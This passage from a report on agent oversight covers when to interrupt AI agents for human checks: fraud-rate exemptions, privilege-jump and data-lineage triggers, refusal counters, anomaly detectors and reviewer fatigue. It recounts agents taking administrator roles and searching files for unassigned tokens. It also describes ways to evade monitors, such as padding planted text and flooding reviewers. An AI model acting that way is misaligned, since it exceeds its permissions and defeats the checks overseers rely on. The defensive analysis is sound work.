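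The most elaborate exemption lets a provider skip strong authentication for larger online payments if its fraud rate is low enough. The permitted fraud rate falls as the payments get larger.

| Largest exempt payment | Highest fraud rate for cards | Highest fraud rate for credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent online payments divided by the value of all online payments of that type over 90 days, including payments that had strong authentication. The provider must also analyse each payment as it happens and find no warning sign, such as an abnormal spending pattern or location. If the rate goes over the maximum, the provider must tell its regulator immediately. After two consecutive quarters above the maximum, the provider loses the exemption for that range of payments until its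 rate is at or below the maximum for a quarter. Auditors check the figures every year.

Companies could borrow this idea and let an agent skip more checks only while its measured record stays good. That record would be harder to measure, because bank customers tend to complain about payments they didn't make, whereas a stolen supplier list may go unnoticed for years. A company would also need to see about 2,300 actions in a row without harm to be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful actions was below 0.13%, and about 30,000 to be equally confident that it was below 0.01%.

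The regulation also limits software that works unattended. Account information services, such as budgeting apps, read bank data on a customer's behalf. When the customer isn't actively asking for the data, a service may read it no more than four times in 24 hours, unless the bank and the service agree on more and the customer consents.

All of these figures may change, because the EU is replacing its payment laws. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the member states adopted their position on 29 October by 27 votes to none. Parliament had not yet voted, so the new rules were not yet law in early November. The compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) bases future exemptions on criteria such as fraud risk, the amount and how often a payment recurs. It leaves the details to technical standards that the European Banking Authority will draft. PwC (2026) expects most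 of the new standards within 12 to 18 months after the law enters into force.

### Meta's daily limits on code changes

Meta uses volume limits on AI-written code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) describes RADAR, Meta's system for reviewing code changes, which can add low-risk changes to the company's codebase without human review. Many of these changes come from RACER, an AI tool that works from runbooks, which are prepared instructions for one type of job, such as removing unused code.

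Each runbook has a daily limit, from 10 to 2,000, on the number of changes it can add automatically. The limits start low, and Meta raises them for runbooks with an established safety record. To qualify for automatic approval, a runbook must have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days, engineers must have seldom reversed or rejected its changes, and it must have produced enough changes for Meta to judge its record. Approved changes then wait for a set period, during which a person can still reject them.

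As in the payment rules, runbooks with a good record get higher limits. But Meta says the limits are meant to stop one runbook from flooding the queue of changes, and the highest limit would rarely restrict a runbook at all. RACER as a whole was adding about 3,000 changes a week at the time, while a single runbook with a limit of 2,000 a day could add 14,000 a week, more than four times as many. That limit may suit a large one-off migration, but it would do little to reveal that a runbook that normally makes 50 changes a day had suddenly made 1,500.

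The limits also don't cover all AI-written changes. Another of Meta's tools uses language models to make bulk changes and has no daily limit, although the automated reviewer examines each change. Adams and colleagues report that changes reviewed by RADAR caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. However, RADAR selects low-risk changes, and the study doesn't measure what the volume limits contributed.

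### Harmless jumps and slow rises

Most jumps in volume have ordinary explanations. The compromise text of the new EU payment law states that an unusual payment order is not in itself a reason to suspect fraud. That sentence concerns when a provider may refuse or return a payment, a much harsher step than asking for confirmation. False alarms are still a problem, and a company can prevent many of them by handling the common causes separately.

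The month-end rise in volume is predictable. Suppose the accounts-payable agent exports 20 records an hour for 28 days and 60 an hour for the last two. A single baseline for the whole month has a mean of about 23 and a spread wide enough to raise the hourly limit to about 56. The detector is then less sensitive on ordinary days and still fires at month-end. Separate baselines work better, with limits of 33.4 for the first 28 days and about 83 for the last two, but the month-end baseline gains only two days of data each month.

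A migration to new software may happen only once, so there is no history to learn from. But someone usually knows about it beforehand and can approve a temporary limit, such as 50,000 records to one destination on one Saturday. Exports to other destinations should still count towards the usual limit that day.

Retries are another common cause of sudden jumps. If a database keeps timing out, the agent may request the same 20 records ten times, and a simple counter will show 200 records. Counting distinct records fixes this. Counting distinct invoices would be risky for payments, because ten drafts for one invoice could become ten real payments.

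The detector can miss a slow rise if its baseline keeps updating, because the baseline rises with the volume. Suppose the system recalculates the agent's baseline every week from the week before, and the agent's exports grow by 10% a week. At 20 records an hour, the limit is 67% above the mean, so a 10% rise doesn't trigger the detector, and the higher figure becomes the next baseline. As volumes grow, the limit gets closer to the mean in percentage terms, and the detector fires after about 40 weeks. By then the agent is exporting more than 900 records an hour, about 45 times the original rate.

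If the company keeps the original baseline alongside the learning one, the CUSUM with its original settings fires in the week after the fourth increase, at about 29 records an hour. Legitimate growth, such as taking on new suppliers, will also set it off. Someone then has to approve a new baseline, so raising the limit is itself a checked action. The new EU text similarly requires strong authentication when bank customers raise their spending limits online.

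## Changes that no single action shows: wider permissions, combined steps and repeated refusals

An agent can stay within its usual folders and volume of activity and still do something its user never wanted. Triggers that catch this need a history of the task, which may have to include what the user asked for, which permissions the agent has gained since then, or how it made the file it is about to send.

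### Jumps in privilege

A jump in privilege is a move to a more powerful action or role. The agent might go from reading data to changing it, from a test system to a live one, or from a narrow role to an administrator role.

A simple trigger records the most powerful kind of action the agent has taken so far in the task. If the accounts-payable agent has only read the supplier table, its first attempt to change a row sets off a check, even if its credential always allowed changes. Systems also need labels so that the trigger can distinguish a test database from the live one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions an internal log of agent misbehaviour that includes attempts to restructure a production database by running migrations.

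The type of action isn't always enough to show that a step-up check is needed. In the billing incident at Anthropic, Claude chose an administrator role instead of a read-only one, a role with more access than the request called for. The job required a change in permissions, so a rule that flags such changes would have flagged the right role too.

A system can measure that gap by listing the new role's permissions that the task doesn't need. A read-only billing role adds little or nothing to the list, but an administrator role adds the power to delete databases and create users, which should trigger a check.

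This comparison has to happen before the agent gets the role. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) defines privilege escalation as an agent independently executing an action outside its permitted set. If the permitted set is whatever the agent's current role allows, nothing the agent does as an administrator will count as escalation.

Agents can also gain wider access without requesting a role. In another case from Anthropic's log, an agent hit a login error and began searching settings files for other access tokens. A token found this way may give the agent far more access than its own token does, so the trigger should also fire when an agent uses a credential that nobody assigned to the task.

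Permissions can also widen slowly. Wang and colleagues point out that "always allow" clicks and session-wide approvals keep expanding what an agent may do, and that there is no principled way to narrow it again. Each addition may look small next to the current permissions, so it helps to compare the agent's permissions with those it had at the start of the task.

### Working out what a task needs

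All of this depends on knowing what the task requires. Shavit (2026), who works for the security company Silverfort, tested a way to find that out in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*.

Before the agent starts, a language model uses the user's request and a list of the available tools to write a plan. The plan lists the tools the task needs, any argument values the request sets (such as a named recipient) and sometimes the order of the steps. Ordinary code then checks every tool call against the plan. The model writes the plan before the agent reads any documents, so an instruction hidden in an invoice can't add a tool to it.

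Shavit used AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents carry out office, travel and banking tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material the agents read. On recorded runs of an older model, the full check cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 45.7% to 3.3%. It also flagged 40% of harmless tasks, partly because plans left out tools that the agent later needed.

Shavit improved the system by letting the agent read the user's own data freely and checking only its other actions. Of the benchmark's 69 tools, 44 only read such data. Shavit still checked a tool that opens web pages, because a web address can carry data out. With this change, and without the rules about order, 4.3% of attacks succeeded and the system blocked 8.8% of harmless tasks.

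Those two figures don't quite describe the same setup. The 4.3% applies only if the system also stops calls that get a milder verdict, a flag. About 27.6% of harmless tasks had at least one flag or block, and that is the relevant false-alarm rate for a step-up system, where a flag leads to a check. A second model that re-examined the flagged calls reduced the rate to 21.1% without clearing any harmful calls.

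The security results also assume that a blocked agent won't find another route. Shavit ran a live pilot with a current agent, but no attack succeeded even without the check, so the pilot couldn't show whether the check helped.

### When permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

A plan can limit an agent's tools and recipients, but the agent can still break a user's rule while using only permitted ones. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the accounts-payable agent. An agent checks supplier invoices against a company's records, and its user wants the outside auditor to receive "summary totals only". The agent then reads a vendor's note with hidden instructions, copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and asks to send the file to the auditor.

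The user allows the email tool and has approved the auditor, and the file name is ordinary. The action is forbidden only because of where the file came from. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the tool call itself.

To detect cumulative violations, they use lineage tracking, which records where each piece of data came from. A monitor outside the agent logs what the agent actually does and never relies on the agent's own account. From the log it builds a graph, whose links show that one file came from another, that the agent copied something, or that someone gained access. A new file inherits the history of everything that went into it:

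lineage(new file) ⊇ lineage(input 1) ∪ … ∪ lineage(input k)

The symbol ⊇ means the new file's history includes at least everything on the right. Renaming report.csv therefore doesn't break its link to the raw rows. However, a legitimate summary also comes from raw rows, so the monitor can't forbid every file with raw rows in its history. It also has to check how the agent made the file, for instance whether it added up the rows or copied them.

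Before an important action, the monitor works out the combined effect. Its verdict is "unknown" if the necessary records are incomplete, "violation" if the effect breaks the user's rule, and "allowed" otherwise. The monitor checks for incomplete records first, so it doesn't treat missing evidence as a sign of safety.

Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor on 120 checkpoints where the next action would break a rule. It detected 107 of them (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. On 120 harmless checkpoints it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice.

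They also let the monitor block actions by two agents built on small open models, stopping both violations and unknowns. Each agent had 120 malicious runs. The agent based on Llama 3.1 8B carried out a forbidden action in 52 of them (43.3%) without the monitor and in six (5.0%) with it. For the agent based on Qwen3 8B, the number fell from 58 to seven. The monitor slightly reduced the number of harmless tasks completed, from 104 to 100 out of 120 for the Llama agent and from 110 to 106 for the Qwen agent.

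They then removed parts of the monitor and made its conditions harder. The results for the Llama agent were:

| Version of the monitor | Cumulative violations detected (of 80) | False alarms (of 120) | Forbidden actions carried out (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full monitor | 69 | 5 | 6 |
| No links between files | 48 | 6 | 18 |
| No memory of earlier steps | 16 | 3 | 31 |
| No comparison with the user's rule | 30 | 15 | 27 |
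| Attacks adapted to the monitor | 60 | 5 | 12 |
| Incomplete records | 51 | 8 | 8 |

Without a memory of earlier steps, the monitor found only a fifth of the cumulative violations, which is good evidence that this kind of trigger needs the history. Without the user's rule, it detected fewer violations and raised three times as many false alarms. When records were incomplete, the monitor also blocked cases it couldn't decide, so few forbidden actions got through, but the agent completed only 76.7% of its harmless tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending undecided cases to a person with a note of what is missing.

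The 120 violating checkpoints cover only 24 attacks, each scripted in five versions. Real records will also have gaps. If an employee downloads report.csv, edits it on a laptop and uploads it again, the monitor may have no record linking the two versions.

### Asking only about data from risky sources

The prototype RTBAS (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also follows data through a task to decide when to ask the user. It labels each piece of text the agent has seen as trusted or untrusted, and as public or private. Each tool accepts only certain labels. A payment tool, for example, might not act on untrusted text without the user's approval.

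Any part of a language model's history could influence its next action, so after one untrusted web page, a cautious system would have to treat everything that follows as untrusted and ask the user about all of it. To avoid this, RTBAS uses a screener to pick out the parts of the history that matter for the next step. Before the agent writes its tool call, RTBAS hides any text that is less trusted or more private than those parts. If the labels on the relevant text are within the tool's limit, the call runs. Otherwise, the user has to confirm it.

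Suppose a user asks the agent to find a cake recipe and buy the ingredients. The shopping list comes from an untrusted website, so RTBAS asks the user to confirm the purchase. If the screener wrongly leaves out a poisoned page, the agent doesn't see that page either, so the mistake is more likely to spoil the task than to let the attack through.

The 2% loss of usefulness reported for RTBAS applies only to AgentDojo tasks under attack. Without an attack, the agent's success rate fell by 10% when the screener was a language model and by 7.4% when it was a small network that measured which text had influenced the output. Tasks in the messaging app Slack were affected most, with success rates of 22% and 33%, because they often involve acting on content from untrusted websites.

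No user took part in that experiment, and RTBAS skipped every call that it would have asked a user to approve. Approving those calls could have let the agent complete some of the tasks it failed, but could also have let an attack through. The finding that RTBAS stopped every attack that broke its policy therefore applies to a user who refuses every request.

A separate privacy test of 37 cases gives a better idea of the friction. Asking every time would have been unnecessary in 11 of them. The version with a language model asked unnecessarily in three and failed to ask when it should have in four others. On banking tasks, it took 9.7 seconds, compared with 4.4 for an unprotected agent.

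The method depends on accurate labels, which developers have to supply. In one AgentDojo case, the planted instruction was in text that counted as the user's own, so RTBAS treated it as trusted.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) uses legitimate runs to learn where the arguments of each tool call normally come from. It allows calls that fit the pattern, blocks those that clearly don't and examines only the ambiguous ones further. For the accounts-payable agent, a bank account number that came from an email instead of the supplier table could depart from the pattern.

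### Repeated refusals

A single refusal is often harmless. Trębacz and colleagues report that, inside OpenAI, Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of the refusals it receives. Several refusals close together are more worrying, because the agent may be trying different ways to do the same forbidden thing.

For example, the accounts-payable agent might fail to open the payroll folder, then try a backup copy of it, then ask for access to the finance director's mailbox. Each attempt also gives the reviewer another chance to miss something harmful. If a reviewer misses 10% of harmful attempts, and each miss is independent of the others, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is 27% after three attempts and 88% after twenty.

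Claude Code and Codex both count refusals by their automated reviewers. According to Anthropic, Claude Code goes back to manual approvals after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If it is running without a user present, it shuts down instead.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex stops its current turn (its work on one message from the user) if that turn has three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. Any review that doesn't end in a refusal resets the count of refusals in a row. After each refusal, Codex also receives an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround, and the counters are useful if it tries one anyway.

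Chance alone will rarely produce three refusals in a row. In March, Anthropic found that its reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If those errors were independent, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million times. But they aren't independent, since an agent with a legitimate need may repeat a similar request and get the same wrong answer. Three refusals in a row are therefore a good sign that the agent is stuck, but not that what it is trying to do is harmful.

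Claude Code's limit of twenty refusals is easier to reach by accident because it covers the whole session. At an error rate of 0.4%, twenty wrong refusals would accumulate after about 5,000 actions. Codex avoids this by counting only recent reviews, but an agent could then spread out its attempts. An agent with nine well-spaced refusals in every 50 reviews would never reach either of Codex's limits, though its refusal rate would be 18%, compared with about 1% in OpenAI's snapshot of normal use.

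These counters also leave out refusals from other systems. A file server might deny the agent access to payroll after the automated reviewer has approved the attempt, in which case the reviewer's count stays at zero. A company could add permission errors to the same count, but should leave out timeouts, which are weak evidence of whether an action was safe.

### Looking for anomalies across a whole session

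The most general approach is to train a detector on the agent's trajectory, the full sequence of its tool calls, usually with their arguments and results. Researchers published many such detectors in 2026. Some studies report the AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen attacked session a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

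*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared detectors on 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. A neural network that used only the tool names, the length of the responses and a coarse numerical code for the arguments reached an AUROC of 0.64. With the text of the arguments and responses, it reached 0.92. The best of the simpler methods, applied to the same text, detected 93% of attacks and raised false alarms on 7% of harmless sessions.

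The neural network did much worse on attacks that changed only an argument, such as a file path, detecting 37% of them. On a second dataset with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the detectors found only 60% to 65% of attacks and had false alarm rates between 21% and 31%.

In Zavrak's main dataset, 86% of the sessions are attacks, whereas a company would hope to see very few. If 20 in every 1,000 sessions were attacks, the best detector would find about 19 of them and raise about 70 false alarms.

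Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, checked eleven earlier evaluations, including Zavrak's, and found that none had varied the share of attacks. One of their own detectors had a respectable AUROC of 0.88, but at an attack rate of 2% it raised about 12 false alarms for every real attack it found.

Hiding the names of all the tools the detector had learned, as if the agent had received a completely new set, also raised its false alarm rate from 19% to 66%. An attacker who controls a document can also pad it to avoid detection. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted text reduced the share of attacks that the detector found from 77% to 3%.

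None of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on one benchmark did better than chance on another. AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta, uses a language model to judge whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal that the user didn't set. It needed no training on either benchmark and reached an AUROC of 0.93 on the second. But with an open model as the judge, it would still raise about nine false alarms for every real attack at a 2% attack rate.

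Shavit's study also suggests that the user's request is a better guide than past behaviour. Shavit combined AgentDojo tasks into longer sessions for twelve invented users, each with a typical mix of tasks and pace of work. In some sessions, an attacker took over one or two tasks. At a false alarm rate of 5%, detectors that looked for departures from the user's habits found only 7% to 12% of these sessions, while the plan-based check found 76%. Real users may have more distinctive habits than invented ones.

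Timing is another obstacle. The detectors in the studies by Zavrak and by Abbasi and colleagues score a session after it has ended, which is useful for an investigation but too late for a step-up check. *TrajAD* (2026), which looks for mistakes in an agent's procedure, instead stops the agent at the suspicious step and goes back one step to try again. Going back can work for a file edit, but not for an email that has been sent. To prevent harm, a detector has to score the session before each important action, when it has less evidence.

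## Deciding whether a change is worth an interruption

An agent can set off a trigger by using a folder of product photos for the first time or by exporting 4,000 supplier records, but only the export is likely to deserve a manager's attention. A decision rule separates such cases by weighing the harm a check would probably prevent against the interruption it would cause.

### The expected-cost rule

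Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, L the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, d the chance that a check stops a harmful action, and c the loss caused by the check itself, including people's time and the delay to the agent's work.

Without a check, the company's average loss is p × L. With one, it pays c and still suffers the harmful actions that the check fails to stop, so its average cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. The check is worthwhile if this second amount is smaller, which simplifies to:

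p × d × L > c

The export might have a 1% chance of being a theft, a theft might lose €50,000, and a manager might catch half of all thefts. Asking the manager would then save €250 on average, well above the €5 that the time and delay cost. If the photo folder has a one-in-1,000 chance of a €100 loss, the same check saves five cents on average, which is less than it costs.

These inputs are guesses, but because losses range from cents to hundreds of thousands of euros, estimating the loss, L, to within a factor of ten is often enough.

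The rule can also be written as p > c / (d × L), which gives the lowest chance of harm that justifies a check. This minimum varies by kind of action. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which covers when an AI assistant should step in or ask a question, also says that a fixed threshold on probability alone may not be the best policy when other features of the actions differ. A detector that uses one cut-off for payroll files and product photos will check too many photos or too few payroll files.

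The rule is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work from 1956 and 1966. Information is worth gathering only if it could change what happens next. A check with d = 0 therefore has no value, however dangerous the action. One example, from Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), is a review that records a rejection but still lets the agent carry out the action.

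### Reversibility and wrongly refused work

L is the loss that remains after the company has repaired what it can, so it is smaller for actions that someone can undo. If r is the chance that someone notices in time and reverses the action, then:

L = r × (cost of undoing it) + (1 − r) × (full loss)

If the accounts-payable agent deletes half of the supplier table, the full loss might be €50,000, but restoring a backup might cost only €300. With a 95% chance that someone notices before the backup expires, the expected loss L is €2,785. Most of that comes from the 5% of cases where nobody notices in time, so a backup reduces L much less if no one is watching the table. If the agent leaks the supplier list, a backup can't undo the damage, and L is the full loss.

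Anthropic grades what Claude Code does in real sessions on a severity scale that follows the same logic. Overwriting a scratch file in the agent's own workspace scores 0 because it is fully reversible. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and irreversible harm to the whole company scores 10.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a simpler policy of always requiring approval for irreversible actions, such as sending an email, and generally not for reversible ones, such as reading a file. This is easy to apply, but it would require approval for every routine email to a supplier and let the agent open payroll files without approval. The guide also lists an action's scope and novelty as reasons to interrupt. In the expected-cost rule, scope mostly affects L and novelty mostly affects p.

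One weakness of the rule is that it treats a 10% chance of losing €100 the same as a one-in-100,000 chance of losing €1 million, since both average €10. A small company might not survive the larger loss. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proposes a similar rule for agents that act on stored memories. The agent may proceed only if its expected loss is low enough and the probability of a loss above a set size is also below a limit.

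The rule also has to include the cost of refusing good work. If a reviewer refuses a share f of harmless actions and each wrong refusal costs W, the check is worthwhile when:

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × W

If the finance manager wrongly refuses 2% of harmless payments, and each one costs €400 in late fees and lost discounts, wrong refusals add an average of about €8 to the cost of each check, more than the €5 of time and delay. For an automated reviewer, c may be less than a cent, so wrong refusals can make up nearly all of the cost.

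### Why most alarms are false

People tend to overlook that the chance p also depends on how rare harmful actions are. Suppose that 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are harmful, and that a trigger catches 90% of harmful actions and raises false alarms on 2% of harmless ones. It would flag nine harmful actions and about 200 harmless ones, so only 4% of its alarms would be real. With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, the figure Anthropic reported for its reviewer in March, the trigger would raise about 40 false alarms, and 18% of its alarms would be real.

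Axelsson described this problem for computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), using the example of a small office whose computers wrote a million log records a day, with two intrusions that each affected ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected the security officer to stop caring about them by then. Nobody had run experiments on this in computer security at the time, but studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

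As in Zavrak's study, a test with many attacks can hide how often alarms would be false when attacks are rare. *StepShield* (2026) reports that 60% of its best detector's alarms were real "even at realistic base rates", but 8.1% of the runs in its test were harmful. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, less than 2% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on the kind of harmless work being done. Abbasi and colleagues kept the attack rate at 2% and varied only how many harmless sessions were hard to tell apart from attacks. The share of real alarms ranged from 4% to 12%. A trigger tested in a quiet week may therefore produce a larger share of false alarms at month-end, if more harmless sessions resemble attacks then.

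Restricting the trigger to sensitive resources reduces the number of prompts and can also make more of them worthwhile. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) points out that limiting checks to high-value decisions can raise the share of alarms that are real. In the example, perhaps 200 of the 10,000 actions touch sensitive resources, including eight of the ten harmful ones.

| Trigger | Harmful actions flagged (of 10) | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
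|---|---|---|---|
| All actions, 2% false alarm rate | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| All actions, 0.4% false alarm rate | 9 | 40 | 18% |
| Sensitive actions only, 2% false alarm rate | 7 | 4 | 65% |

Restricting the trigger raises the share of alarms that are real more than cutting the false alarm rate to a fifth does. But it leaves the two harmful actions elsewhere unchecked, which is acceptable only if they would do little damage.

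How much a false alarm disrupts work depends on what the system does next. If it holds one action while the agent gets on with other work, the delay may be small. If it stops the whole agent, the disruption depends on how many tasks contain at least one false alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 2% per action, a task with 50 harmless actions has a 64% chance of at least one, assuming that the alarms are independent. In practice, alarms tend to cluster. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), which tests detectors on agents drawn into leaking information, a 5% rate per action would have interrupted 69% of tasks if alarms were independent, but it interrupted 59%.

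Even so, a trigger can be worthwhile when 96% of its alarms are false, because an action that sets it off has about a one in 23 chance of being harmful, compared with one in 1,000 for actions overall. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of alarms for robots, calculates a break-even false alarm rate by dividing the saving from stopping real failures by the extra cost of a false alarm. A similar calculation works here. If each harmful action costs €1,000 and a check stops half of them, the nine real alarms save €4,500 on average. That would pay for 900 checks at €5 each, so the false alarm rate could rise to almost 9% before the trigger cost more than it saved. This assumes that the reviewer stays equally careful through all 900 checks.

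### How repeated requests weaken a check

Approval fatigue reduces d. In an experiment by Anthropic, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. When d falls, the chance of harm must be higher to justify a check. The table shows the minimum chance of harm that justifies a €5 check, for an attentive reviewer and a tired one.

| Loss if the action is harmful | Minimum chance of harm if d = 50% | Minimum chance of harm if d = 5% |
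|---|---|---|
| €100 | 10% | Never worthwhile |
| €1,000 | 1% | 10% |
| €10,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| €100,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

When the potential loss is €1,000 and 4% of a trigger's alarms are real, acting on an alarm is worth the cost if the reviewer is attentive, but not if the reviewer is tired.

Some of the best real-world evidence comes from medicine. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners around New York, who received about 1.3 million clinical reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per patient visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient.

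Total workload made no clear difference to whether clinicians accepted reminders, and they didn't become less responsive to new reminders over the following months. This suggests that crowding and repetition reduce acceptance more than the total number of requests does. But the study is observational, and it measures acceptance rather than good judgment. The additional reminders may have been less useful.

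Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled what reviewer fatigue means for an agent's approval policy. Turan, an independent researcher, labelled 125 actions by coding agents: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Most were deliberately difficult. They included ambiguous actions such as installing a software package, disguised deletion commands, and harmless commands that looked alarming. A guard made of fixed rules and an AI model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100 and escalated those above a threshold, meaning that it sent them to a human reviewer. Turan assigned these costs:

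| Turan's label | Cost if the guard allows it | Cost if the guard escalates it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

With these penalties, escalating almost everything gave the lowest total, and the guard could catch every dangerous action only by also escalating nearly every safe one. But two-thirds of the actions in the set were dangerous. In ordinary work, if one action in 1,000 belonged in the blocked category and the rest were safe, escalating all 1,000 would add up to 1,000 penalty points, and allowing them all would add up to 50. The finding that this guard needs a human for nearly every decision therefore applies to a very hard set of actions and is weak evidence about an agent's ordinary work.

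Turan also tested whether reviewers would agree on what is risky, using three AI personas instead of people. The personas, instructed to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance, labelled the same actions. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The pragmatic persona labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Some disagreement was built in by these instructions. But even with better measurement of p, a company has to decide whose tolerance for risk its threshold should reflect.

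The main result comes from a simulation in which the reviewer tires. After n requests, the reviewer's chance of stopping a dangerous action is:

d = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

A reviewer with a capacity (C) of 25 makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, but stops only 60% of dangerous actions by the 45th request and 20% from the 65th onwards. A dangerous action gets through if the guard allows it or if the tired reviewer approves it. Raising the escalation rate therefore means that the guard misses fewer dangerous actions but the reviewer misses more.

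| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at the best rate | Danger let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, a company can make its agent less safe by asking for more approvals. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by flooding the reviewer with harmless requests before the harmful one.

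Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not fit it to data from real reviewers, so the simulation shows what would happen if people tired this way. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, unlike Anthropic's testers, and never recovers during the run. The best rate of 64% is specific to this set of actions and is not a useful target elsewhere.

Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), which used a different curve for people classifying images. On that curve, reviewers improve during a warm-up period, then get worse, and start fresh in the next session. The curve draws on psychological research, but the paper's experts were also simulated. If real reviewers also need to warm up, sending them very few requests could be a mistake too.

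### When to check during a long task

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied how late checks also waste people's time when an agent makes a mistake early and keeps building on it. They first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to check the work.

Most people first checked whether the result was right. If it wasn't, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake, corrected it, and had the agent redo everything from there.

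Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model that chooses when to ask for confirmation. Its inputs are the chance that the agent gets each step right and the times needed to confirm, diagnose and redo. Suppose the user has already verified step i, the next check is after step j, and the first mistake is at step m. If every step takes the same time, the user spends:

time = confirm + (m − i) × diagnose + correct + (j − m + 1) × redo

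The model weights each possible mistake by its probability and adds the expected time for the rest of the task. It then works backwards from the last step to find the schedule with the shortest total time.

In one simulation, confirming the work takes 10 seconds, diagnosing a mistake takes 3 seconds per step, and redoing the work takes 10 seconds per step. If an agent makes a mistake at step 2 of a 12-step task and the user checks only at the end, finding the mistake and redoing the work takes 126 seconds, plus the time to explain the correction. A check after step 4 cuts the 126 seconds to 46. When nothing goes wrong, checks after steps 4 and 8 add 20 seconds of confirmation.

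In a test of the model's schedules, 48 people supervised simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person tried both the model's intermediate checks and a single check at the end. Intermediate checks reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.54%), and 81% of participants preferred them. The average confirmation was also 38% shorter, because people had fewer steps to remember.

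Intermediate checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late. Six of each person's seven tasks contained a mistake, so the average time saved would be smaller with a more reliable agent. The study compared intermediate checks with a single check at the end, so it did not test whether people would have done as well with evenly spaced checks. In the simulations, the model's schedule was only slightly faster than the best schedule with randomly placed checks.

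The model minimises lost time and was not designed for security. It assumes that people always recognise a wrong result, although participants in the first study failed to identify the error in five of 40 trials. It also assumes that the agent can redo any step, which isn't true of leaking a file or paying a fraudster. For a 16-step task, the model's schedule has a check after almost every step when the agent gets 70% of steps right, but only one, at the end, when it gets 99% right. A check at the end is too late if one of the steps exports the supplier list. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions account for more than lost time and require checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

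### Setting the threshold

In both models, the best amount of checking is between none and all, but the models differ on how one check affects the next. In Turan's simulation, each request beyond the reviewer's capacity makes later checks worse. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, intermediate checks made each confirmation quicker. Both could be true, since a few checks on one task help a person keep track of it, while dozens of unrelated requests tire them. Nobody has measured at what point one effect replaces the other.

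The models also differ on how to treat an unreliable agent. Zhou and colleagues' model adds checks as the agent makes more mistakes. In Turan's model, a reviewer who is already at capacity can't take on more checks, so the company has to give the agent less to do or find another way to check its work.

If Turan's curve is even roughly right, the cost c is much larger than it looks. Suppose the reviewer is past capacity and 20 more requests will follow that day, each with a 4% chance of being harmful and a possible loss of €10,000. One more request lowers d by 0.02 for all 20, which costs €160 on average. That is far more than the €5 of time and delay, so a threshold based only on the €5 will be far too low for a busy reviewer.

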